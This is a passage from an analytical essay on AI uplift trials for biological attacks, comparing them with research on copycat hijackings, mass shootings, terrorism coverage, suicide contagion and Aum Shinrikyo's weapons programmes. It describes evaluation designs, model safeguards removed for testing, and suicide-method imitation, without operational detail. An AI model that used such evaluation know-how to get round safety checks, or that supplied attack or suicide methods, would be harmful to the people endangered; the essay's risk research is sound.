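The two trials used models of the same generation, so better models can't explain the gap. Part of the gap comes from comparing an odds ratio with a plain ratio. The remaining gap is still large, with ratios of about 3.4 in the desk trial and 1.4 in the laboratory trial.

The kind of task probably matters most. If the task is a written question, a model can produce the finished answer and the participant only has to submit it. Participants often did worse than the models did alone. In routine molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2 percent without human help, almost twice the score of novices who had models. The desk trial therefore largely measured how often people submitted a good answer that a model had given them. In the laboratory, participants had to use the model's advice to produce living cells or a correct piece of DNA.

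Participants in the laboratory trial needed some tacit knowledge, such as how to keep cells free of contamination, which biologists usually learn from a mentor. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach these skills better than a written conversation.

But tacit knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Keeping cells alive depends heavily on it, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded without a teacher, and models seemed to help most with this task. Models helped less with assembling DNA, which depends more on choosing the right sequences and chemicals. The models often suggested the wrong ones, so the obstacle there was bad information rather than poor manual skill. People with models sent in their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no quicker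 to request the right ones.

An expert might have noticed the errors. A novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, so the same model can be more useful to someone who already understands the subject. Benchmarks don't measure this problem because experts write the questions and include all the relevant details and the right technical terms.

Some participants also made limited use of the models. Two-fifths never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of an experiment might help a model identify what had gone wrong. Still, those who used the models more were not significantly more likely to keep their cells alive, so a lack of practice with chatbots may not have been the main obstacle. Over the eight weeks, people without models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced.

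Trusting a model also has different consequences in the two settings. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which makes sense when the models outperform the people using them. But in a laboratory, a novice who trusts a wrong DNA sequence may spend days on an experiment that can't work.

### Plans on paper

In most other uplift studies, participants plan an attack or gather information but do no laboratory work. Leaving out the laboratory work makes these studies safer and cheaper, but someone then has to judge whether a plan would have worked.

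In an early study, published in 2024, the research institute RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without a model. Gupta and colleagues report that the two sets of plans did not differ significantly in how workable they were (p = 0.64). If models made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance about 64 percent of the time. OpenAI published a study the same year that also covered planning and finding information. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because they tested models far weaker than today's.

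Anthropic ran longer planning trials with novices before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift as notable and say it contributed to the company's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They add that earlier uplift studies had very few participants, some only 8 to 10. A 2025 pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory took place in a real laboratory but had at most ten participants, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

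Gupta and colleagues ran the largest planning trial, with 527 participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. One group planned with a search engine on the first day and revised their plans with a model on the second. Another group had only the search engine, and a third had the model from the start. Experts in the relevant science and in terrorist operations graded the plans without knowing who had used a model.

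The researchers counted an uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least 10 percent of the marking scale. It also had to appear both when people used the model to write a plan from scratch and when they used it to improve an existing one. No measure met this standard for the 139 people in the biology part. Such a strict test makes false positives less likely but can miss a moderate effect, so the model may still have helped to some extent.

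The revision test also had no control group. Nobody revised a plan on the second day without a model, so second drafts could be better because of the extra day of work. This would make the model look more helpful than it was, so the negative result for biology is more convincing.

Reflection AI ran a much smaller trial of Beam. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to plan how to recreate a dangerous virus, ten with Beam and ten with Kimi K3. The participants didn't know which model they had. An expert marked the plans against 14 criteria, which left out several key points so that the marking scheme would not help an attacker.

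The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85 percent of that group's total points. Beam refuses dangerous biology requests much more often than Kimi K3, so refusals may explain its users' lower scores.

Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial had no internet-only group, so it can't measure uplift directly. But such a group could not have scored below zero, so the average uplift in this sample was at most 0.4 points for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3. A more worrying possibility is that a model helps one person in ten a great deal, and the average wouldn't show it. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the person who scored 56 would have done as well with a search engine.

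| Trial | Task and comparison | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND (2024) | Planning a biological attack, with or without a model | 15 teams | No significant difference |
| Hong and colleagues | Eight weeks of laboratory work, with or without models | 153 | 4 of 77 finished with models, 5 of 76 without |
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology problems on a computer, with or without models | 57, of whom 47 randomly assigned | About 17% accuracy with models, 5% without |
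| Gupta and colleagues, biology part | Planning an attack with a model or a search engine | 139 | No material uplift |
| Reflection AI | Planning with Beam or Kimi K3, no internet-only group | 20 | Average score 0.4 with Beam, 6.6 with Kimi K3 |

### Objections to these trials

The most obvious complaint is that the samples are too small. By a standard formula, a trial would need roughly 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds from the 6.6 percent they observed. Researchers need fewer people if they record progress through each stage, as Hong and colleagues did, or choose tasks that about half of the internet group can finish, though easier tasks resemble a real attack less closely.

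A shortage of people who can run larger trials may be a bigger obstacle than money. One of the people who ran the laboratory trial takes this view, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million and estimates that the LAB-Bench tests cost $2.9 million. The trial took a team of four more than a year.

Models also improve faster than researchers can test them. Developers released four leading models during the laboratory trial, and the results came out six months after it ended. The METR post proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether cheaper benchmarks still predict what people can do. This would work only for closed models, because their developers can still tighten safeguards if a later trial finds more risk than the benchmarks predicted.

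Old trials keep some of their value because the internet group's success rate doesn't depend on how good the models are. That rate is useful to know, since experts disagreed before the laboratory trial about what novices could do on their own. Researchers can use it to decide how many participants a new trial needs. The new trial would still need its own internet group, since websites change and its participants may be more or less able than the earlier ones.

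Refusals could make models look less useful than they would be to an attacker who gets around the safeguards. Hong and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using models without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. In the desk trial, 89.6 percent of the people with models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. But most of the questions covered difficult, legitimate laboratory science, so someone who openly asked for help with a weapon might have had more difficulty.

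Some critics think novices are the wrong people to test. A trained biologist already has the hands-on skill that novices lack and can spot a wrong answer, so a model might remove an expert's last obstacle but leave a novice stuck. On the other hand, experts know more to begin with, so they may have less to gain. The METR post calls for trials with teams of experts but warns that they will be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and researchers would have to define success at something nobody has done before. Novices are still worth testing because there are so many of them that even a small rise in their success rate could add more capable people than a large rise among experts.

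It is also unclear whether trials overstate or understate what an attacker could do. Participants in the laboratory trial had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. They also attempted the tasks separately and never had to connect them into one process. But they had only 156 hours and weren't allowed to study at home, while a determined attacker could spend years on the project and learn to use models better.

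Finally, developers often test their own products. Gupta and several of his colleagues work for Amazon, which developed the model they tested, and Reflection AI used its trial to help justify releasing Beam. Both companies used the same outside firm, Nemesys Insights, for expert help. Blind marking and criteria fixed in advance limit how much a company can influence the result, and Gupta and colleagues did publish an unwelcome finding, a material uplift for radiological weapons. They report that the model no longer met the threshold after further safety training and an update to its content filter, but the public can't verify the retest.

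The laboratory trial was more independent, but it still had ties to the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

### What the internet group can already read

Even a perfect study comparing people who use a model with people who use only the internet would not show whether attack descriptions in training data make the model more dangerous. The internet group can read any public description, so its success rate already reflects whatever people learn from them.

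Suppose *I* is the success rate with the internet alone. *U* is the rate with the internet and a model trained on everything, and *F* is the rate with the internet and a model trained on the same data without attack descriptions. Then

U − I = (F − I) + (U − F)

The trials estimate the total uplift, meaning how much further people get with a model than with the internet alone. Part of that uplift would come even from a model that had never read an attack description, for example because it explains general science well. The rest is what the descriptions added. None of these trials varied the models' training data, so they can't separate the two parts.

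A model can help people get much further than the internet alone even if it learned nothing useful from attack descriptions. If 20 percent of people open the Harlow safe with the internet alone and 30 percent do with either model, whether or not it was trained on the descriptions, the whole gain comes from general ability. A model that learned a great deal from the descriptions may also show no uplift, because people in the internet group may have found and read the same pages.

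In the desk trial, novices with models did better than novices with only the internet on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the eighth, a long virology design problem, they scored 53.4 percent and the internet group scored 58.2 percent, which is too close to count as a difference. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the published paper that describes the method for this problem. They suspect the models' advantage disappeared because nobody had to search for the right text.

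If so, much of a model's value to a novice may come from finding the relevant document, and it matters less whether the model learned the contents in training or looked them up. But the evidence is thin, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this problem and some models refused to help with it. The models also didn't receive the paper automatically, so participants who relied on them may have ignored the best source they had.

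### A trial with filtered models

To measure U − F, researchers could again use stage magic as a harmless stand-in and train two models that differ only in whether their training data explains particular tricks. Each novice would have a few weeks to learn an illusion with one of the models and perform it on video. Experienced magicians would then mark the videos without knowing which model each novice had used.

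| Group | Internet | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | none |
| 2 | yes | trained without explanations of tricks |
| 3 | yes | trained on everything |
| 4 | no | trained without explanations of tricks |
| 5 | no | trained on everything |

Comparing groups 2 and 3 would show how much the explanations add when people can look things up online, as most attackers can. Comparing groups 4 and 5 would show how much the explanations add when the model's training is the only source. If they made a large difference without the internet but none with it, participants or the models themselves had probably found the missing text online. Records of what people searched for could confirm this.

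Participants would not need to know which model they had, since both would look and behave like ordinary chatbots. This is an advantage over comparisons with the internet alone, where people know what they have been given and may try harder or give up sooner as a result.

Suitable models would be hard to obtain. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues released are probably too weak to guide a beginner through weeks of practice, whatever data they were trained on. Roland and colleagues developed removable modules that could supply both versions, but have tested them only in similarly small models. A convincing trial would probably need a large developer to train a much bigger model and let outsiders run the comparison.

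The experiment would also need many participants. If 30 percent of people succeed with the filtered model, the researchers would need about 280 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 40 percent with the unfiltered one. To detect a rise to 33 percent, they would need about 3,000 per group. They could reduce these numbers by having each person learn several illusions, with a different model for each and in random order, although people would carry over some skill from one illusion to the next.

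Scoring each stage of an illusion separately would also help. Some stages depend on a secret found only in explanations of the trick, and others on general principles or practice. If attack descriptions mainly supply arbitrary details, people with the filtered model should fall behind only at the stages that depend on a secret. If both groups get stuck at the stages that need practice, removing the explanations would make little difference to how many people finish.

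## Do people copy attacks they have seen reported or dramatised?

People learned about attacks from newspapers, books and films long before language models existed, and researchers have looked for imitation effects for more than fifty years. Most studies test whether publicity makes attacks more frequent, not whether it changes the methods used, because counting attacks is much easier than finding out where each attacker learned their method.

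### Hijackers who got away with it

Airline hijacking provides some of the best evidence that publicity affects how often attacks happen. In *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking*, Landes counted 19 incidents outside the United States from 1961 to 1967, 174 from 1968 to 1972, and 56 after 1972. The United States also had a wave of hijackings in the same years.

In 1986 Robert Holden fitted a mathematical model to the American hijackings of 1968 to 1972. He separated hijackers who only wanted to be flown somewhere, often Cuba, from those who made other demands, usually for money. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, report his main results:

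| | Transportation | Extortion |
|---|---|---|
| Further attempts set off by each successful hijacking | 0.75 | 2 |
| Median delay | 60 days | 44 days |
| Share of all attempts that the effect accounts for | 53% | 85% |

The first and last rows fit together if about 71 percent of transportation attempts and 43 percent of extortion attempts succeeded (0.53 / 0.75 and 0.85 / 2). Averaged over successes and failures, each attempt then set off *n* others, where *n* is 0.53 or 0.85. Those attempts set off others in turn, so one hijacker who acts independently eventually accounts for

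1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1 / (1 − n)

attempts, including his own. That comes to about 2 for transportation and nearly 7 for extortion. Because *n* is below 1, each wave dies out unless new hijackers keep starting independently.

Holden found no such effect after failed hijackings. Failures also made the news, so coverage alone can't have prompted the new attempts, and would-be hijackers were probably responding to evidence that the crime worked. Dugan and colleagues found the same pattern in their own data, which was especially complete for 828 hijackings worldwide before 1986. New attempts became more frequent after several successes close together, but not after several failures.

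The best-known successful hijacking for money took place in November 1971, when a man calling himself D.B. Cooper took over an American airliner, extorted $200,000 and escaped by parachute. Nobody ever found him. Dugan and colleagues describe a rash of hijackings for money after that. Cooper's imitators may have learned from him both that it could be done and how to do it.

Weak airport security could also produce this pattern, since it makes hijackings more likely to succeed and more tempting to attempt, but imitation better explains at least part of the wave. Weak security should have encouraged both kinds of hijacker at once, whereas Holden found that successes led only to more attempts of the same kind. Security certainly mattered too. Landes estimated that without the compulsory searches introduced in 1973, the United States would have had 41 to 67 more hijackings over the next four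 years than the 11 it had.

### Mass shootings

Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, looked for a similar effect in 232 American mass killings from 2006 to 2013, each with at least four victims. Killers used guns in 176 of them. The researchers assumed that each killing temporarily raises the chance of another:

expected killings on day t = baseline(t) + N × Σ [e^(−(d−1)/T) − e^(−d/T)]

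The sum covers all earlier killings, and *d* is the number of days since each one. *N* is the number of further killings that one killing sets off, and *T* is the average delay before they happen. The baseline follows the running average of the data, so a slow rise or fall over the years doesn't look like contagion.

For killings with guns, the best fit was N = 0.30 and T = 13.2 days. By these figures, a killing raises the chance of another the next day from about 4 in 100 to about 6 in 100, and the effect then fades. The 13 days is an average, though newspapers often say that the danger "lasts 13 days". More than a third of the extra killings would come after 13 days, and about a tenth would come more than a month after the first killing.

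The estimates are also very uncertain. The 95 percent interval for *N* runs from 0.12 to 0.56, so contagion could account for between 21 and 99 of the 176 killings. The interval for *T* runs from about 4 to 47 days. For school shootings, the estimated effect was slightly smaller (0.22) and lasted about as long.

The researchers didn't measure news coverage. They suspect that national news spreads the effect, because killings close together in time were no closer geographically than others. They found no significant contagion among shootings with three or fewer deaths, and suggest that these are too common to be sensational. But the estimate for these shootings was 0.28, almost the same as for mass killings with guns, with a wider margin of error. The smaller shootings may therefore be just as contagious as the mass killings, or neither may be contagious.

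### The same killings, the opposite conclusion

In *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013* (2017), Lankford and Tomek studied the same 232 killings and reached the opposite conclusion. They compared the real dates with 500 sets of random dates and found no more clusters than chance would produce. In a more direct test of publicity, they compared killings that had received different amounts of public attention, and again found no evidence of short-term contagion. They allow that people may copy killers over longer periods.

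*Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings* (Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez, 2018), a reply to Lankford and Tomek, argues that the first of these tests had little chance of detecting contagion. Lankford and Tomek had counted how many killings came within 14 days of the previous one. Random timing predicts about 69 percent and the contagion model 71 percent. The predictions are close because the model adds killings in the first week and leaves correspondingly fewer for the second. With 232 killings, chance alone moves that share by about three percentage points, so the test could not detect a difference of two.

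This is a good explanation of why the studies disagree, but it doesn't settle which are right. Towers and colleagues show that their model fits the gaps between killings better than a model with random timing at a constant rate, but some of that advantage could come from changes in the rate unrelated to imitation. Their 2015 test is more convincing because it let the baseline rate vary in the models both with and without contagion.

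A third study, King and Jacobson's *Random Acts of Violence?*, supports chance as the explanation. It examined 323 mass killings from January 2006 to October 2016 and found them evenly spread over time. Within categories such as family killings and public killings, the events seemed to be "memoryless", meaning that the time since the last one doesn't help predict when the next will come. This test, too, could easily miss an effect as small as the one Towers and colleagues estimate.

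The choice of data may matter even more than the statistical method. Boyd and Molyneux (2021), in *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes*, applied the same method to four lists of American mass shootings. They used the data to estimate how quickly the effect fades, whereas Towers and colleagues had assumed a particular curve.

| List | Shootings | Further shootings set off by each | Share of these within two weeks |
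|---|---|---|---|
| Brady Campaign | 477 | 0.90 | 23% |
| Stanford | 262 | 0.72 | 60% |
| Gun Violence Archive | 2,669 | 0.66 | 90% |
| Mother Jones | 92 | 0.46 | 2% |

Nearly all of the imitation happens within two weeks on one list and almost none does on another, which is strange if imitation works in one particular way. The lists define a mass shooting differently, which explains some of the variation. Boyd and Molyneux also assumed that the baseline rate of shootings stays constant. If shootings become more common for any other reason, their method will tend to count the increase as contagion. On the Mother Jones list, 40 percent of the shootings are in the last five years. The estimate that earlier shootings set off nine in ten of those on the Brady list is hard to believe.

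In their rough estimates, shootings with the most victims set off fewer others than shootings with four or five, both on the Stanford list and in the Gun Violence Archive. This also counts against the idea that more coverage simply leads to more imitation, because the deadliest shootings get the most coverage.

The evidence for contagion is weaker for mass killings than for hijackings. Mass killings are so rare that a few coincidences can create a false pattern or hide a real one.

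A small short-term effect is therefore possible, but these studies don't establish it.

### When a disaster takes over the news

Terrorism is harder to study in this way because coverage and attacks influence each other. Newspapers write more about a country where a group is stepping up its campaign, and that campaign will produce more attacks regardless. A simple comparison would therefore show attacks following coverage even if nobody in the group had read it.

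Jetter (2017), in *The effect of media attention on terrorism*, got around this by looking for times when coverage fell for an unrelated reason. When a natural disaster strikes the United States, the *New York Times* has less room for terrorism abroad. An American hurricane shouldn't affect what a group in another country is planning, so if attacks there also fall, the drop in coverage is the likely cause. In simplified form:

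attacks per article = (change in attacks after a disaster) / (change in articles because of the disaster)

Using data on 61,132 days with attacks in 201 countries, Jetter estimates that each article about terrorism leads to 1.4 more attacks in the following week, which corresponds to about three casualties. At that rate, if disasters displaced 10 such articles, there would be 14 fewer attacks. He thinks it unlikely that groups only postpone their attacks until the news is quieter.

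*Mediated Terrorism* (2017) applies the same idea to al-Qaeda and to six American news outlets, including CNN and Fox News. The average level of coverage appeared to cause between 1.2 and 2.3 attacks in the next week. The study used deaths from disasters anywhere in the world, which is riskier than using only American disasters. An earthquake in a country where al-Qaeda operates might disrupt the group directly, and American disasters avoid most of that problem.

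The figure of 1.4 attacks per article can't apply to every article. If each attack led to one article and each article caused 1.4 attacks, terrorism would grow without limit. The figure can hold only if attacks average fewer than about 0.7 articles each (1 / 1.4), or if the articles that a disaster displaces have an unusually large effect. Multiplying 1.4 by the number of articles about terrorism in a year would therefore be meaningless.

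Jetter's study has the strongest design of those on violent attacks, but its result isn't evidence that anyone learned a method. Terrorist groups want attention and may attack more when they get it, much as hijackers tried again when earlier hijackings succeeded. A group can do that without reading anything about how others carried out their attacks.

### Suicide

Researchers know much more about imitation in suicide, mainly because suicides are far more common than hijackings or massacres, which makes smaller effects detectable. In 1974 the sociologist David Phillips compared American suicide figures before and after front-page newspaper stories about suicides between 1947 and 1968. Suicides usually rose after a story, and rose more when it had more publicity. He called this the Werther effect, after the hero of Goethe's 1774 novel, whose suicide some readers were said to have imitated.

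In a 2020 *BMJ* paper, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues combined the results of the later studies. After news of a celebrity's suicide, suicides rose by 13 percent over the following weeks (95 percent confidence interval, 8 to 18 percent). When the reports gave the method, suicides by that method rose by 30 percent. For suicide reports in general, most of them about people who weren't famous, one more article made no clear difference to the number of suicides.

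The last two results help separate the effect on the number of suicides from the effect on the method used. Suppose the reported method normally accounts for a fifth of all suicides. A 30 percent rise in that method would add only 6 percent to the total, so other methods must account for the rest of the 13 percent rise. Celebrity reports would then both increase the number of suicides and shift some people towards the reported method. This calculation is only a rough guide because the two estimates come from different sets of studies.

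Publication bias is a concern throughout this literature, since studies that find a link are more likely to be published than studies that find none. Domaradzki (2021), in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, reviewed 108 papers and concluded that the vast majority support a real, causal link. Counting papers doesn't help if the negative ones were never published, and Sisask and Värnik (2012), in *Media Roles in Suicide Prevention*, warned of this risk in their review of 56 papers. The celebrity result is more reliable than most, because the dates of the deaths are public and researchers can't easily choose them to suit a theory.

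### Do reporting guidelines help?

Many countries have guidelines that advise journalists not to describe the method of a suicide or sensationalise the death, and to include stories of people who came through a crisis. Such stories may prevent suicides. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character in *The Magic Flute* whom others talk out of suicide.

*Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies from 11 countries. After guidelines came out, the share of reports that left out the method rose by about a third. Journalists also gave accurate information about prevention more often and blamed a suicide on a single cause less often.

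It is much less clear whether fewer people died. Only three studies measured suicides, one in Austria and two in Canada. Their combined rate ratio was 0.97, or 3 percent fewer suicides, with an interval from 16 percent fewer to 11 percent more. The results also differed greatly between studies. Suicides fell most in Austria, particularly in regions where journalists worked closely with the people who wrote the guidelines. One would expect that regional pattern if the guidelines worked, but the Canadian results were less encouraging, and some Canadian journalists had opposed the guidelines.

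This evidence doesn't establish that changing news coverage saves lives, although people often cite reporting guidelines as proof that it does. The case for the guidelines rests mainly on studies of what happens after detailed or prominent reports, and on the advice being easy to follow. Scotti Requena and colleagues still recommend the guidelines and consider them unlikely to do harm.

### A film about a bomb on an airliner

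In December 1966 the American network NBC showed *The Doomsday Flight*, a television film by Rod Serling in which a disturbed mechanic hides a bomb on an airliner and demands money. The author Marc Scott Zicree counted eight similar threats to airlines in the six days after the broadcast (quoted in Pearson, *The Twilight Zone's Rod Serling Accidentally Inspired Real Bomb Threats*).

Television stations kept showing the film, and the threats apparently continued. According to an August 1971 newspaper report reproduced in Refused Classification's *Censorship of Skyjacked (1972)*, John Shaffer, the head of the US Federal Aviation Administration, wrote to 500 television stations in 150 cities asking them not to show the film. He said anonymous telephone threats to local airlines rose significantly each time it was on.

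The most elaborate case came from Australia. On 26 May 1971, according to *The Qantas Bomb Hoax*, a record from the National Film and Sound Archive of Australia, a man named Peter Macari told Qantas that he had hidden a bomb on a flight from Sydney to Hong Kong. He demanded $500,000 and directed officials to an identical bomb in an airport locker to show that he was serious. The plane circled for more than five hours, but there was no bomb on board. SlashFilm's *The Twilight Zone's Rod Serling Wrote 'Speed On An Airplane'* lists this among the threats the film inspired, and the scheme closely resembles the plot.

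The story is persuasive but has gaps. Eight threats in six days is hard to interpret without the number that airlines received in an ordinary week. After the first few, airlines and reporters would also have paid more attention to calls they might otherwise have ignored. Shaffer's claim is better evidence, because local stations showed the film on different dates. If threats rose in each city just after its own broadcast, a national trend couldn't explain it. But his letter gave only his conclusion, without the counts needed to check it.

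Nearly all of these imitators telephoned threats, which takes no bomb and no skill, so a viewer could copy the plot in a few minutes. The film seems to have given them an idea and a script for a hoax without teaching them how to build the mechanic's bomb.

### Violent films and quieter evenings

Dahl and DellaVigna (2009), in *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?*, found less violent crime on days when more people watched violent films. This is evidence against the idea that dramatised violence generally makes people violent. They compared the audiences for violent films in American cinemas from 1995 to 2004 with the number of assaults on the same days. For every extra million people who watched a violent film, violent crime between 6 p.m. and midnight fell by 1.1 to 1.3 percent. They estimate that such films prevented almost 1,000 assaults on an average weekend.

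Their explanation depends on who is in the cinema and what they would have done otherwise. Violent films attract people who are more likely than average to commit an assault, and someone who is watching a film isn't in a bar or a fight. Cinema-goers also seem to drink less, which would help to explain why the effect outlasts the film. The measured change combines two things:

change in assaults = (assaults that the film provokes) − (assaults that viewers would otherwise have committed)

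Dahl and DellaVigna find indirect evidence that violent films make viewers more aggressive, as laboratory experiments suggest. But going to a film also keeps people away from activities more likely to lead to violence. This second effect is larger, so violent crime falls overall. The laboratory studies miss it because all their participants spend the time in a laboratory, whichever film they watch.

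A later study, *Advertising, Movies and Crime*, found the same overall drop, but violent crime rose in some local markets, fell in others and showed no significant change in the rest. Testing many markets will produce a few increases by chance, but provocation may also outweigh distraction in some markets despite the overall drop.

Neither study contradicts the account of *The Doomsday Flight*. Keeping someone busy for an evening can prevent an assault, because most assaults are impulsive, but a person who plans an extortion can make the call the next day. Dahl and DellaVigna found no effect in the three weeks after a film, but their design couldn't measure longer-term effects, and a handful of people copying a particular crime wouldn't be detectable among thousands of ordinary assaults.

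### Copying the method

In a 2002 study, the criminologist Ray Surette asked 68 young people in custody for serious or violent crimes whether they had ever tried to copy a crime from the media, and about a quarter said they had. He concluded that the media affect the form of crime more than the amount, because people who copy a technique have usually already decided to offend.

Offenders' accounts may be inaccurate, because they may blame a film to seem less responsible or forget where an idea came from. The survey also can't show what these young people would have done without the film. Still, Surette's conclusion fits the clearest case of a text that changed a method.

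In 1991 an American publisher released a book of instructions for suicide. Peter Marzuk and colleagues compared New York City medical examiner records from the year before and the year after. Deaths by the method the book recommended rose from 8 to 33, and in 9 of the 33, investigators found evidence that the person had seen the book. The total number of suicides did not change significantly.

This is stronger evidence than a coincidence of timing, because the book was found at the scene of some of the deaths. We can't quite conclude that the book changed how people died but not how many died. New York had several hundred suicides a year, and a total of that size can easily vary by 25 or more from one year to the next. Even if all 25 additional deaths were of people who would otherwise have lived, the total might look the same.

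Vehicle attacks on crowds are an example of a method spreading between attackers. Such attacks had happened before 2014, and al-Qaeda propaganda recommended them in 2010, but they became much more common in Western countries after 2014. In July 2016 a man killed 86 people with a lorry in Nice, and attacks in Berlin, London and Barcelona followed within about a year. Far-right attackers used the method in 2017, and a man who hated women used it in Toronto in 2018. Vincent Miller and Keith Hayward, in the *British Journal of Criminology* in 2019, treat the spread as imitation because these attackers used the same technique despite having different ideologies.

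Different attackers may also have chosen vehicles because guns and explosives are hard to get in much of Europe and vehicles are everywhere. That explains the method's appeal, but it explains less well why the method became common only after 2014, since vehicles had been available for a century. News reports probably helped by showing what a lorry could do. Unlike a published software exploit, the reports didn't teach a technique, because the attackers could already drive.

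### A memo about Western warnings

Warnings may also spread an idea. In 2001 the journalist Alan Cullison bought a computer in Kabul that al-Qaeda members had used, and he later published some of its contents in *The Atlantic*. In a memo from April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group, wrote that they had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only because their enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

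Security experts often cite al-Zawahiri's memo as a reason to be careful in public discussion. It deserves more weight than most statements by attackers, because he was writing to a colleague and had no obvious reason to mislead him. But he was also arguing for a weapons programme, and citing the enemy's fear of such weapons helped his case. He may also have misremembered where the idea came from, since people remember this less well than they suppose.

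The claim that al-Qaeda knew nothing of such weapons before the warnings is doubtful. A former member testified in an American court in 2001 that the group had tried to buy uranium in the early 1990s, so its interest in unconventional weapons began before the memo. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. The attack was reported around the world and prompted many of the Western warnings, and it may also have prompted al-Qaeda's interest.

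If al-Zawahiri was right, al-Qaeda had picked up the belief that the weapons were easy to make, but not the knowledge of how to make them. He then looked for scientific publications and trained people. As far as the public evidence shows, al-Qaeda had not produced a usable biological weapon by the time it lost its Afghan bases in late 2001.

### Aum Shinrikyo's two programmes

Aum Shinrikyo had far more resources, including a great deal of money, its own laboratories and members with scientific degrees. The police largely left it alone for several years, and it could read the published literature. For a 2011 report from the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members in prison and reconstructed what had happened.

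The cult's biological programme failed: it tried several times between 1990 and 1995 to spread disease or toxins, but caused no known deaths. In 1993 members sprayed bacteria from a building in Tokyo, and neighbours complained about the smell. Scientists later analysed samples and found an animal vaccine strain that is harmless to people. Danzig and colleagues attribute the failures partly to a lack of tacit knowledge. The cult also seems to have been poor at testing its own work.

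The cult's chemical programme did produce a weapon, though the cult repeatedly had trouble making and spreading it. Its attacks in 1994 and 1995 killed about twenty people and injured many more. The chemists had access to the same kind of literature as the biologists and worked for the same leader, so the difference in results probably came from the subject and the people. Danzig and colleagues conclude that chemical weapons were more accessible to the cult than biological ones.

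Aum is only one case, and its imprisoned members may have played down what they knew when describing their crimes. The cult's leaders also interfered constantly and often changed their plans, so a better-run organisation might have got further with the same books. But Aum's biologists had years to study the published accounts and still couldn't use them to make a working weapon.

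## How does a model's learning differ from human imitation?

A newspaper story about an attack reaches most of its readers within a day or two, but it may reach a language model months later, when a developer collects the page for a training corpus. The table compares the two cases.

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers learning | Prominent coverage, success, resemblance to the attacker | Many documents in varied wording |
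| What they take up | Often an idea or a motive, sometimes a technique | Facts and procedures, and to some extent ways of behaving |
| How long it lasts | Weeks for most waves, years for some methods | As long as anyone runs the model |
| How many people it reaches | Many readers, very few of whom act | Any user who asks |
| Hands-on skill | Only with practice | None, though a model can advise a person or program a robot |

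People seem most likely to imitate acts that are prominent or successful. Successful hijackings led to further attempts while failed ones didn't, and reports of celebrity suicides had a clear effect that reports of ordinary suicides lacked. People are also more likely to imitate someone who resembles them. Schmidtke and Häfner (1988) found that after German television showed a series about a student's suicide in the early 1980s, suicides rose most clearly among young men close to his age. A single report can be enough to prompt imitation if it reaches a susceptible person.

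A model usually needs repetition to learn something, and a story gets no extra weight in training because it was on a front page. But prominence still matters indirectly, because hundreds of websites will retell a famous attack in their own words, and models learn best from varied repetition like this.

People often get an idea or a motive from a description of an attack. The callers who imitated *The Doomsday Flight*, for example, made bomb threats but didn't plant bombs. Models learn more of the technical content. They probably learn arbitrary details from the documents that state them and general procedures from many harmless texts. A dramatic report without technical detail may therefore be more likely than a dull technical appendix to prompt human imitation, but the appendix may be riskier in a training corpus.

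Waves of imitation usually fade within weeks or months, although vehicle attacks kept spreading for years. A model can also lose what it has learned, but only while training continues. Once the developer stops training, the weights stay fixed, and the next model will probably train on many of the same pages.

It is hard to compare how many people are affected by human imitation and by a model's learning. Only a tiny share of the people who watched *The Doomsday Flight* made threats. A model that has learned a method can explain it to any number of users who never saw the original text, but only if they ask and the safeguards don't block the answer.

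Neither a person nor a model gains practical skill from reading alone. A person can then practise, but a model can only advise. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, that advice made no measurable difference to how many novices finished. According to a later analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, such trials understate the risk, and current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. That finding shows that the advice is good, but not that a novice could follow it.

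Laboratory robots could reduce the manual skill an attacker needs, though few would-be attackers have access to them. In three laboratory tests that Chan and colleagues describe, a liquid-handling robot running programs written by an OpenAI model assembled DNA with the expected sequences. Another system grew cells about as well as people do by hand.

### Who supplies the motive

A model's learning differs from human imitation in the role of motive. Imitation studies count acts, and every act requires a person who wanted to commit it, whether publicity created that wish or only encouraged it. A model in ordinary use answers requests, so even if it was trained on a thousand accounts of hijackings, it can contribute to another only when someone with a reason to hijack a plane asks for help. Holden's estimates of how many attempts one hijacking prompts therefore have no equivalent for models.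 The closest measure is uplift multiplied by the number of people who ask.

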